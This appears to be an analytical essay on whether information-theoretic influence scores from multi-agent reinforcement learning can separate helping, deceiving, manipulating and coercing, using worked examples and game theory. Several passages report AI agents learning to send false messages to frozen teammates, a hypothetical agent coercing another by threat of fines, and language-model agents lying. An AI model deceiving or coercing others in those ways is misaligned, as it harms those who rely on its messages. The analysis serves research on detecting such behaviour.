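# Whether divergence-based influence measures distinguish helping, manipulating and coercing

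## Influence scores and the kinds of influence they might separate

An influence score measures how much an act by one agent, the influencer, shifts the probabilities of another agent's actions. The second agent is called the target, and either agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Divergence-based scores use a method from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. They compare how the target is likely to behave given what the influencer did with how it would behave on average across the things the influencer might have done. A larger difference between the two indicates a stronger influence.

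Strong influence can be welcome or unwelcome. A traveller might turn back at a bridge because someone gave him a true warning, gave him a false one or threatened him with a knife. Can an observer tell from a high influence score alone whether the influencer helped, manipulated or coerced him? If not, what else would the measurement have to include to distinguish these cases?

### KL divergence and mutual information

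The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under $p$. Base-2 logarithms give an answer in bits. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has the same formula with natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

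If someone believes a coin is fair, so that $q$ gives heads and tails 0.5 each, but it really lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, interprets such a number in terms of how probable the data would be if $q$ had generated them. At 0.53 bits, each further toss multiplies the probability that a fair coin would produce such a record by roughly 0.69 in the long run, so the belief that the coin is fair soon becomes untenable.

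The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten are both 0.53 bits from a fair coin, so the divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction. The order of the two distributions also matters. If someone expects either biased coin and gets a fair one, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

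Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and shows Ben a green light for heads and a red light for tails. After green, Ben turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1; after red, the probabilities are reversed. A bystander who cannot see the light has one bit of uncertainty about which way Ben will turn, because both turns are equally likely. Seeing the light reduces that to about 0.47 bits. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the light and the turn. The lopsided coin gave the same figure because of how the score is defined.

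### The formula of the influence score

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their agents collected ordinary reward from simulated games and a second reward for changing what the other agents did. An agent's total reward at each step was $\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the game, $c$ is the influence score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. For one influencer and one target, the score is

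$$c(a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(b\mid a,s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a}p(b\mid\tilde a,s)\,p(\tilde a\mid s)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the influencer's act and $b$ ranges over the actions open to the target. The target's situation, $s$, consists of what it can observe and, in the fuller version of the formula, what its internal memory holds from earlier steps. So $p(b\mid a,s)$ is the target's distribution over its next action, given its situation and the influencer's act. The formula compares this with the sum after the double bar, which averages the target's responses to the counterfactual acts $\tilde a$, the things the influencer could have done instead. Each response is weighted by $p(\tilde a\mid s)$, the probability that the influencer would have done $\tilde a$. If there are several targets, the total score is the sum of their individual scores.

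Jaques and colleagues can call the result causal because they hold $s$ fixed. Otherwise, a shared cause could look like influence, as when two strangers open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. In a simulation, the designers know every input to the target's decision, so they can change the influencer's action and hold the rest constant. In a later version of the method, each influencer learned its own model of the other agents and used it to predict how they would have responded, so the score is only as accurate as those predictions.

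In Ann and Ben's case, the two lights are equally likely, so Ben's averaged behaviour is an even split. The green light shifts his probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.53 bits, the same as the lopsided coin. The red light also scores 0.53 bits.

Why is the average score a mutual information? Jaques and colleagues give a short proof. The mutual information between act and action is

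$$I(A;B\mid s)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a,b\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)\,p(b\mid s)}$$

The joint probability $p(a,b\mid s)$ equals $p(a\mid s)\,p(b\mid a,s)$. Substituting this product into the fraction cancels $p(a\mid s)$ and leaves $p(b\mid a,s)$ over $p(b\mid s)$. The remaining $p(a\mid s)$ can then move outside the sum over $b$. That sum is the KL divergence used as the score, so the mutual information is the score averaged over the influencer's acts. Jaques and colleagues still trained on the score of the single act because mutual information is symmetric between the two agents, whereas the score measures the influencer's effect on the target and shows which of the influencer's acts had that effect.

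Because of the averaging, the score depends on how often the influencer takes each action as well as on how the target responds. In the table below, Ben reacts to each light as before, and only the frequency of Ann's green light changes.

| How often Ann shows green | Score of a green light (bits) | Score of a red light (bits) | Average: mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
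| 90% of the time | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| Always | 0 | never shown | 0 |

A habitual act scores low because the formula compares it with an average made up mostly of that same act. The actual act enters that average with weight $p(a\mid s)$, so no score can exceed $\log_2$ of $1/p(a\mid s)$, which is one bit for an act with even odds and zero for a certain one. Jaques and colleagues describe the averaged distribution as the target's policy if it did not consider the influencer. That description does not fit the bottom row, where Ben still turns left nine times in ten because the light is green, yet the score is zero. The formula compares an act with the influencer's other likely acts, not with the influencer's absence. A racketeer who threatens the same shopkeeper every Friday without fail would score zero for each threat.

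Other measures can replace KL divergence. Jaques and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two, and pointwise mutual information, which uses only the log ratio for the action the target took. (If Ben sees green and turns left, that is log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits; if he sees green and turns right, it is about −2.3.) They found the reward robust to the choice of measure. In their first experiment, the best settings they found used Jensen–Shannon for one game and the pointwise measure for the other. This robustness concerns how well the agents learned to play. It also suggests that a different divergence is unlikely to separate help from coercion, since all these measures are calculated from the same action probabilities.

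Jaques and colleagues hoped that rewarding influence would lead agents to coordinate, and reported that it did in their games, but they conceded that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) say more directly, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, that the reward is for causal effect on other agents' actions, whether or not either side gains from it.

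### Working definitions of five kinds of influence

The names for kinds of influence come from ordinary speech and moral philosophy. Philosophers dispute most of the boundaries between them, but rough definitions are enough to show what a score would have to detect.

To *inform* someone is to tell them something true that bears on their choice and let them choose. For example, a woman tells her friend that the 8:15 train isn't running, and the friend takes the bus. This is about the most innocent kind of influence, but it isn't perfectly innocent, because the informer decides which truths to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, gives the example of nutrition labels, whose accurate figures may lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste.

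To *deceive* someone, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of an unmarried person who wears a wedding ring. Deception can also use a true statement, as when an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a rich physician. It does have to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

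The definition also excludes honest mistakes. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, Paul forms a false belief and stays at home. Many philosophers would say he was misled but not deceived, although some allow that people can deceive by accident. On the majority view, Steffi neither informed Paul nor deceived him, so a scheme that sorts every message as either informing or deceiving cannot classify hers.

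*Manipulation* is the hardest of the three to define. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion, which is influence by giving reasons, and coercion. A working definition is therefore influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. A standard example is the guilt trip. A mother who has run out of arguments for her grown son to come home for the holiday sighs that she supposes she will manage alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists ten such tactics that someone might use when reasons have failed, including charm, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and playing on a fear, though the entry includes the caveat that not everyone will count all ten as manipulation.

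The list does not rest on an agreed definition of manipulation. Some accounts say that manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, others that it tricks the target, and others that it applies pressure short of coercion. A few philosophers doubt that one definition could cover all the cases. It is also unsettled whether everything between persuasion and coercion counts as manipulation. A job applicant who wears a good suit hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating the panel. The working definition excludes this case only through the word "objectionable", which depends on a moral judgement that no one has yet reduced to a measurement.

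*Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening to make the alternatives worse, as a robber does when he says "your money or your life." Most recent discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion sets out in simplified form. One person coerces another when he aims to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will attach a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence. Nozick's version leaves out brute force, which acts on a person's body rather than through her choices, though some theorists count it as coercion.

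Much of the difficulty lies in telling threats from offers, because the two have the same logical form. The robber will harm the passer-by if and only if she keeps her valuables, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday if and only if the customer keeps his money. The usual account distinguishes them by a baseline, the situation the target would have been in without the proposal. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber proposes to make his victim worse off than the baseline if she refuses. People who don't pay normally get no holiday, so the travel agent's customer loses nothing by refusing. The influence score uses a different baseline, an average over whatever the influencer tends to do, so the racketeer's weekly threat scores zero even though it is plainly coercive on the usual account.

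To *assist* someone is to make it easier for them to reach a goal they already have. For example, a neighbour might hold a door open for a woman carrying a crate. This helps her by changing her surroundings, and it needn't change anything she believes. Jaques and colleagues built a small example of this, in which one agent can open a box that confines another, and the influence score jumped when the box opened.

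The five kinds of influence can overlap. A robber with an unloaded pistol both deceives and coerces, since on Nozick's analysis a threat must be credible but need not be sincere. A guilt trip may rest on a lie. On accounts that treat manipulation as trickery, deception is one form of manipulation. So it may be a mistake to expect a measure to assign each act a single label. Using it to detect which of several features are present seems more realistic.

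### What the action probabilities leave out

These definitions depend on five things, none of which is how far the target's behaviour moved. A score would need to take those five things as input to separate the kinds of influence.

The observer first needs to know the facts. Whether the colleague informed her friend depends on whether the train was running, and a record of how often the friend takes the bus doesn't contain that. The observer also needs to know the target's goals, because opening a door helps a woman who wants to go through it but not one who wants to keep her cat inside. Coercion requires knowing the target's options as well. A robber and a travel agent can both end up with the target's money, but the robber gets it by making refusal dangerous. To detect this, the observer has to know what each option would have led to if the influencer had never spoken.

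The target's reasoning is harder to observe. Joseph Raz, whom the manipulation entry quotes, holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts how she reaches her decision. If he is right, two targets could have the same options and behave the same way, but differ in whether they were manipulated because of how they came to act. The influencer's intent can also make a difference. If Steffi had known about the Friday talk and wanted Paul to miss it, she could have kept him at home using the same words with the same effect, but she would have deceived him.

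## Five acts with the same influence score

A worked example shows how much those omissions matter. A traveller wants to cross a river and can take the left road or the right road, each of which leads to its own bridge. A flood has destroyed one bridge, and he thinks each is equally likely to be the one still standing. Crossing has a utility of 2.75 for him, in arbitrary units. A fallen tree lies across each road, and climbing over it has a utility of −2.2.

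### The guide's five acts

The traveller usually takes the road that looks better to him, but not always. He follows a logit rule, which makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this as a standard assumption in programs that infer what people want from what they do. A person who follows it is "noisily rational". If $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the values he expects from the two roads, the rule is

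$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_L-V_R)}}$$

Only the difference between the roads enters the formula. If they look equally good, he goes left half the time. If the left road looks better by 2.2, he goes left 90% of the time, because 2.2 is roughly the natural logarithm of 9 and odds of nine to one are 90%. With no guide, he expects 0.5 × 2.75 − 2.2 = −0.825 from each road, so he is equally likely to take either. (He might do better to stay at home, but for now suppose he has to travel.)

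A guide stands at the fork and favours each road equally often. Today he favours the left, and he does one of five things.

- **He tells the truth.** The left bridge stands and the guide says so. The traveller believes him at 90%, so he expects 0.9 × 2.75 − 2.2 = 0.275 from the left road and 0.1 × 2.75 − 2.2 = −1.925 from the right.
- **He lies.** The right bridge stands, but the guide says that the left one does. The traveller can't tell this guide from an honest one, so he again believes him at 90% and expects the same two values.
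- **He makes a threat.** The guide says that he will fine the traveller 2.2 for taking the right road, and the traveller believes him.
- **He clears a tree.** The guide drags the tree off the left road, which saves the traveller the climb.
- **He tells a frightening story.** While looking down the right road, the guide describes a drowning that happened long ago in another country. It is no evidence about either bridge, and the traveller's beliefs about the bridges don't change. But it fills him with dread of the right road, and the example simply stipulates that the dread weighs on him as much as a cost of 2.2.

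| What the guide does | Value of left road to the traveller | Value of right road to the traveller | Difference | Chance he goes left | Influence score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | 0.275 | −1.925 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.531 |
| Lies | 0.275 | −1.925 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.531 |
| Threatens a fine | −0.825 | −3.025 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.531 |
| Clears a tree | 1.375 | −0.825 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.531 |
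| Tells a frightening story | −0.825 | −3.025 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.531 |

The last column comes from the formula in the previous section. On days when the guide favours the right road, the probabilities are reversed, so the traveller's average behaviour is an even split. Each act therefore shifts him from an even split to 90% and 10%, as Ann's green light shifted Ben, and scores the same 0.531 bits. The mutual information between the guide's acts and the traveller's choices is also 0.531 bits, because the reversed acts get the same score.

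The scores would still tie if a single guide chose among all ten acts, five for each road. As long as he favoured neither road overall, the average would be an even split. He could also say nothing on some days, because the traveller splits evenly then too. This average matches what the traveller would do with no guide, so the tie doesn't come from the racketeer's problem, in which a habitual threat scores zero.

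The rows for the threat and the cleared tree differ by exactly 2.2 on both roads. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this kind of ambiguity as harmless, since adding a constant to every reward leaves a person's ranking of the options unchanged. The difference doesn't affect predictions of which road the traveller takes, but it matters a great deal for telling help from coercion, because the guide who threatens has made one road worse and the guide who clears a tree has made one road better.

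Similar acts were possible in the simulations that Jaques and colleagues ran. In the game with the trapped agent, an agent trained on ordinary reward never opened the box once its behaviour had settled, while one trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box resembles clearing the tree. In their two main games, agents could also fire a beam that took one point from the shooter and fifty from anyone it hit. If an agent changed course because another's act signalled that the beam was coming, the formula would count that change the same way it counted the trapped agent leaving the box.

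### Other measures of the same probabilities

A different formula cannot break the tie if it uses the same three inputs. Let $f$ be any rule, existing or new, that calculates a score from these inputs: the target's action probabilities after the influencer's act, the target's action probabilities after each act the influencer might have chosen instead, and how likely the influencer was to choose each act. If all three are the same for two acts, $f$ must give both acts the same score.

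The guide's five acts all have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.147 bits), the same KL divergence with the two distributions swapped (0.737 bits), and the same change in the chance of going left (40 percentage points). A neural network trained to classify the kind of influence from these probabilities would have to give all five acts the same label.

The argument applies only when the probabilities are equal, and it doesn't show that threats and true reports always have equally large effects. In some settings threats may have much larger effects than stories, and an observer who knew this could use the score to make a reasonable guess about which had occurred. But he would have learned that pattern from cases he already knew to be threats or stories, and he would misclassify a small enough fine or a frightening enough story.

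Adding a time lag, so that the measure relates the guide's act to what the traveller does an hour later, only changes which probabilities go into the formula. The same is true of transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the influencer's past acts reduces uncertainty about the target's next action, once the target's own past is known. Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) because lagged mutual information can be positive when two systems share a history or a common signal but exchange nothing. Transfer entropy is better at finding the direction of influence, but its formula uses only transition probabilities. If the traveller comes back every day to a newly flooded river, and each choice depends only on what the guide has just done, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits for all five kinds of guide.

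Transfer entropy is also further from causation than the score that Jaques and colleagues used. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse, but he conceded that both might be responding to an outside trigger. Transfer entropy can also change when the underlying influence doesn't. In *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, Pang and Wang (2025) simulated a flock in which they could set the strength of influence themselves. With that strength fixed, noise in the influencers' movement increased information transfer and noise in the followers' movement reduced it.

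An influence score can still be useful for controlling how much agents influence each other. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a method that uses rewards to raise or lower the transfer entropy between two agents. The idea is that raising it may help them collaborate, while lowering it lets one resist the other. The method adjusts the amount of influence but doesn't determine what kind it is.

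Researchers generally use evidence other than the size of the effect to identify the kind of influence. In *Persuasion*, a survey of campaigns aimed at consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) ask how far persuasion changes behaviour and, separately, whether it works through people's information or their preferences. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) define persuasion, deception and coercion by the process behind each, but measure all three by the same shift in the target's decisions. To establish which kind occurred, they rely on the influencer's instructions and on graders who check the influencer's claims against documents.

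### Whether richer data would separate the acts

The best objection is that the example records one choice and nothing afterwards. A real observer could watch the traveller at the river, see how he reacts to learning the truth, or find out what he would have done had the facts been different. Such data can separate some of the acts, but the question is whether the record of behaviour is enough to do so on its own.

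After a true report, the traveller who follows the guide's advice crosses the river, and after a lie he turns back. The road he takes settles whether he can cross. So if the score covers both his choice of road and whether he crosses, with the bridges held fixed and the guide's two possible acts still weighted equally, his probabilities are still 90% for one sequence of actions and 10% for another, and the score is still 0.531 bits for all five acts. The records for the truth and the lie now differ, but the amount of change is the same. To learn anything from the difference, the observer has to use it as information about the facts, inferring from the traveller's turning back that the bridge was down and so that the guide's statement was false.

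The traveller's reaction to the truth separates more of the acts. Suppose that, just before he sets out, someone he trusts completely tells him which bridge stands. Any fine still applies, any cleared tree stays cleared and any dread remains. The logit rule then gives these chances that he goes left:

| What the guide did | If the left bridge stands | If the right bridge stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
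| Told the truth | 94% | does not arise |
| Lied | does not arise | 6% |
| Threatened, cleared a tree or told the story | 99% | 37% |

The traveller's chance of going left falls from 90% to 6% when the guide lies and the second person tells the truth. It would fall by the same amount if the guide told the truth and the second person lied, because the traveller would still believe the second person. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer can identify the liar only by knowing which bridge stands.

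If the other bridge had survived, the honest guide would have named the right-hand bridge, and the traveller would probably have gone right. The liar would also have changed his story, so his victim would have switched roads too. The threat, the cleared tree and the frightening story have nothing to do with the bridges, so in those cases the traveller's choice would have stayed the same. This comparison distinguishes the truth and the lie from the other three acts, but to distinguish the truth from the lie, the observer must also know whether the traveller switches towards the standing bridge or away from it.

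Giving the traveller another option separates the threat from the cleared tree, which none of these tests does. Suppose he can also stay at home, which is worth zero to him. He stays at home 53% of the time with no guide, 41% after the truth or the lie, 67% after the threat or the story, and 19% after the guide clears a tree.

The extra option helps the observer only if he knows that the guide has not changed the value of staying at home. Suppose the guide threatens to fine the traveller 2.2 for taking the right road and also 2.2 for staying at home. The left road, the right road and staying at home are then worth −0.825, −3.025 and −2.2. With the left tree cleared instead, they are worth 1.375, −0.825 and 0. Each value is 2.2 higher, so the differences between the options are the same. The traveller stays at home 19% of the time in both cases, and his choices don't show the observer which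 one occurred.

The threat and the story still give the same results in every test. An observer could tell them apart by asking the traveller what he expects to happen on the right road. The threatened man expects a fine, while the frightened man expects the same as before. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends something close to this for economists, who face a similar difficulty when they try to infer preferences from choices.

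Manski's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four care only about their own money and think a smaller offer is too risky. Because the offers alone aren't enough to identify the fair-minded proposers, Manski argues for asking people how likely they think different outcomes are. This remedy is sensible, but it requires data about beliefs as well as choices.

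Even an observer who knew what the traveller would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what he wants from that alone. This bears on a possible defence of the influence score, that every reaction in these tests is still behaviour and so complete knowledge of behaviour would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which is how he turns his wants into actions, including his mistakes and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

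The traveller who avoids the road with the fine may therefore dislike fines and choose sensibly, or love fines and reliably choose what he likes least. The second description is implausible, but it fits everything he does. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the wants and the planner gives a description of about the same complexity as the original.

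They also apply this reasoning to manipulation. Suppose an influencer changes how someone behaves. The person may still be rational and now want something different, or he may want what he always wanted but the influencer has overridden his judgement. Both descriptions can predict the same behaviour in every situation. After the frightening story, the traveller may now dislike the right road, or the story may have led him to act against an unchanged preference. Whether the guide manipulated him depends partly on which of these is true, and choosing between them requires an assumption about what he wants.

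People make such assumptions about each other all the time, often without noticing. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob, who has been betting confidently. She holds a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens, and she calls. She may want the money and be playing the odds, or she may think Bob's confidence means he has the tens and want to flatter him by letting him win. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could learn more by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. But the observer would then have to know what Alice knows about the cards and, as they point out, already assume a good deal about how people's actions reflect what they want.

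## Whether a free listener is influenced only when it benefits

An observer would not need to know what a target wants if the target responded to influence only when it gained by doing so. Jaques and colleagues defend their influence score this way. They accept that physical acts can influence another agent in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages are different because a listener is free to ignore one that contains nothing of value. The listener also learns how to act from its own game reward alone, so it should come to respond to messages only if responding earns it more. If they are right, a high influence score for a message is a sign that the message helped the listener.

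### The message experiment

Jaques and colleagues tested the idea with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply.

At every step, each agent sent one symbol from a small set, and all the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. Each agent had one policy for acting and another for choosing symbols, and only the second received the influence reward. For most of training, groups with this reward collected more apples in total than groups whose symbol policies received only game reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol policy no game reward.

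To test whether listeners benefited from being influenced, Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions with different training settings and random seeds. Agents that responded more to messages tended to receive more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, rising above its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues take this to mean that listeners attended to a speaker only when doing so benefited them.

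They also found that the influence-trained agents matched their symbols more consistently to their own actions. That alone is weak evidence of communication. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed what they would do next but had no effect on other agents. The influence score avoids this problem because it measures the listener's response.

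The correlations are harder to interpret. They compare whole training runs, and a good learning rate could make agents better at both using symbols and picking apples, even if neither skill helped the other. They also can't show that each influential message helped. An agent that gains from ninety messages and loses by ten will still show both high responsiveness and high reward. The rarity of influence doesn't show that it helps either. If messages shift a listener's behaviour by one bit in one step out of twenty and otherwise have no effect, influence exceeds its average in 5% of steps whether those messages were helpful or harmful.

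### Why listening can pay when some messages do harm

The argument does have a sound core. Let $u(b,x)$ be the listener's payoff from action $b$ when the state of the world is $x$, and let $m$ be the message it hears. Then

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,x)\mid m]\;\ge\;\max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,x)]$$

The left side is the listener's average payoff if it chooses the best action after each message. The right side is its average payoff if it never listens and always takes the single best action overall. The left side can't be smaller, because a listener could always take that same action after every message. The inequality only concerns an average, so it can hold even if the speaker often lies.

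Suppose a listener can't see an orchard that has ripe apples on half of all days. Walking there earns 1 if the apples are ripe and loses 2 if they aren't, while staying put earns nothing. Without advice, the listener stays put. A speaker who can see the orchard says "ripe" on every ripe day and on some unripe days, because it wants the listener out of the way.

| Unripe days on which the speaker says "ripe" | "Ripe" messages that are false | Listener's best response to "ripe" | Listener's average gain per day | Average influence score (bits) |
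| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | Walk | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 29% | Walk | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 38% | Stay put | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row the speaker lies too often and the listener stops responding, as Jaques and colleagues would predict. In the middle row the listener is right to keep listening, even though it loses 2 on 29% of the messages that send it to the orchard. A true "ripe" and a false one both score 0.51 bits. The listener gains four fifths less than it would with an honest speaker, but the influence score is only 12% lower.

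A speaker rewarded only for influence would do best here by telling the truth, which counts in favour of Jaques and colleagues. This also limits what their best Cleanup setting can show, because agents there had nothing to gain in the game from choosing a misleading symbol. In the best Harvest setting, game reward did count towards the choice of symbols.

### Lies, fixed trust and threats

Influence indicates even an average benefit to the listener only if the two agents interact repeatedly, the listener has learned how reliable the speaker is, the speaker cannot punish the listener, and neither agent's interests change.

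In the games Jaques and colleagues studied, a speaker who lies loses future influence over the listener, so lying brings no advantage. They note that this may not hold in one-shot interactions. A man who sells a tourist a counterfeit train ticket and never meets her again loses nothing when she finds out. She was free to walk away and was thinking only of her own journey. She bought the ticket because earlier ticket sellers had been honest with her, and the lying guide at the fork relies on the same kind of trust.

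The tourist will probably be warier next time, but a listener with a fixed habit of trust won't be. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models such a listener, which assumes any stated fact is true with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. That rule doesn't depend on how often the speaker has lied before.

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to such listeners. They trained six agents to explore a grid as a team, sharing messages about what each observed. Only the first agent to reach a cell was rewarded for it. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and let it learn while they kept the others' policies frozen. Later, they let the team learn again.

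| Stage | Average score of the team | Score of the self-interested agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team alone | 67.1 | – |
| Team frozen, newcomer unable to send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Team frozen, newcomer able to send messages | 45.6 | 103.7 |
| Team learning again | 60.8 | 32.9 |

The newcomer learned to mislead its teammates while they could not adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second network to decode the team's messages and found that the newcomer's were false. Once the teammates could adapt, lying no longer helped the newcomer, and it scored lower than it had when it sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. When the newcomer had a separate area to explore and nothing to compete for, being able to send messages made no difference to the scores.

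These results support the free-listener argument for listeners that keep learning but contradict it for listeners that have stopped. The frozen agents had good reason to trust messages while they were learning, because their teammates shared their goal. That trust became a weakness only when the speaker changed. However, the newcomer had an unusual advantage, because its training method adjusted its messages according to how they changed its teammates' actions.

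A credible threat can work on a listener that never stops learning. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest could fire the fifty-point fining beam described earlier. Suppose an agent is about to pick five apples when a neighbour sends a symbol. In the past, the neighbour has fined the agent nine out of ten times that it stayed after that symbol. The expected reward is 5 − 0.9 × 50 = −40 for staying and 0 for leaving, so the agent leaves. The neighbour gets the apples, which can easily outweigh the reward it loses by firing occasionally.

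The symbol contained useful information, and the agent did better by heeding it than by ignoring it. But the agent would have had five apples if the neighbour had left it alone. The inequality above does not cover this case, because it assumes that the neighbour's policy affects only what the listener knows and not what the listener's actions lead to. Threats could produce the correlation that Jaques and colleagues found, since agents that obeyed would earn more than agents that took the fine. Jaques and colleagues don't report any such threats, though their games made them possible.

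Interests have to stay the same because a speaker's record is a poor guide once its motives change. A con man who repays several small loans on time has an excellent record until he borrows a large sum and disappears. The problem also arises without fraud. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner faces a stable decision problem only while the agents around it keep to fixed policies, which they don't do when they are learning too.

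### Cheap talk between agents with different interests

Economists have studied the free listener for decades under the name "cheap talk". *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) uses the term for messages that are free to send, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a speaker can convey this way when it knows more than the listener but wants something different. They found that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. If the two sides coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the listener expects to do better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria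 exist, but the theorem still holds.

In a standard version of the model, the truth $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener picks a number $y$ and loses $(y-x)^2$, so it wants to match the truth. The speaker loses $(y-x-b)^2$, so it wants the listener to pick a number that is too high by $b$.

Let $b$ be 0.1. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would exaggerate every one, so exact reports can't remain credible, but a coarse report can. The speaker says "low" if the truth is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the listener picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 would like the listener to pick 0.4, which is halfway between those two numbers, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. The message reduces the listener's expected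 loss from 0.083 to 0.031. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, no informative message is credible.

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), if the speaker and listener want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. But if one's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both the payoffs they would have had if the messages were meaningless.

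The theory therefore supports the claim by Jaques and colleagues that a free listener doesn't lose on average by listening. But the theorem assumes equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to what the other actually does, so the listener already knows how the speaker's messages relate to the truth. It doesn't apply to a listener who is still learning this.

Experiments with learning agents have given mixed results. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that selfish agents failed to negotiate by cheap talk, while agents that also valued each other's reward succeeded. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) showed that a speaker and listener with partly competing interests can learn to communicate, and that they communicate more when the game is more cooperative. The paper also distinguishes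 communication from manipulation, which an influence score alone can't do.

Recent studies of language models also find that communication brings both benefits and lies. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), talk raised the joint efficiency of competing negotiators from 18.0% to 63.2%. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that could declare their intentions coordinated better but also used the declarations to deceive.

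In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had reinforcement learners play both sides of Crawford and Sobel's game. The learners settled into equilibrium play, and messages were less informative when the speaker's bias was larger. The programs had no memory of past encounters and represented members of a large anonymous population. This suggests that a listener can learn how far to trust speakers in general without meeting the same one twice, although an individual speaker still loses nothing by lying.

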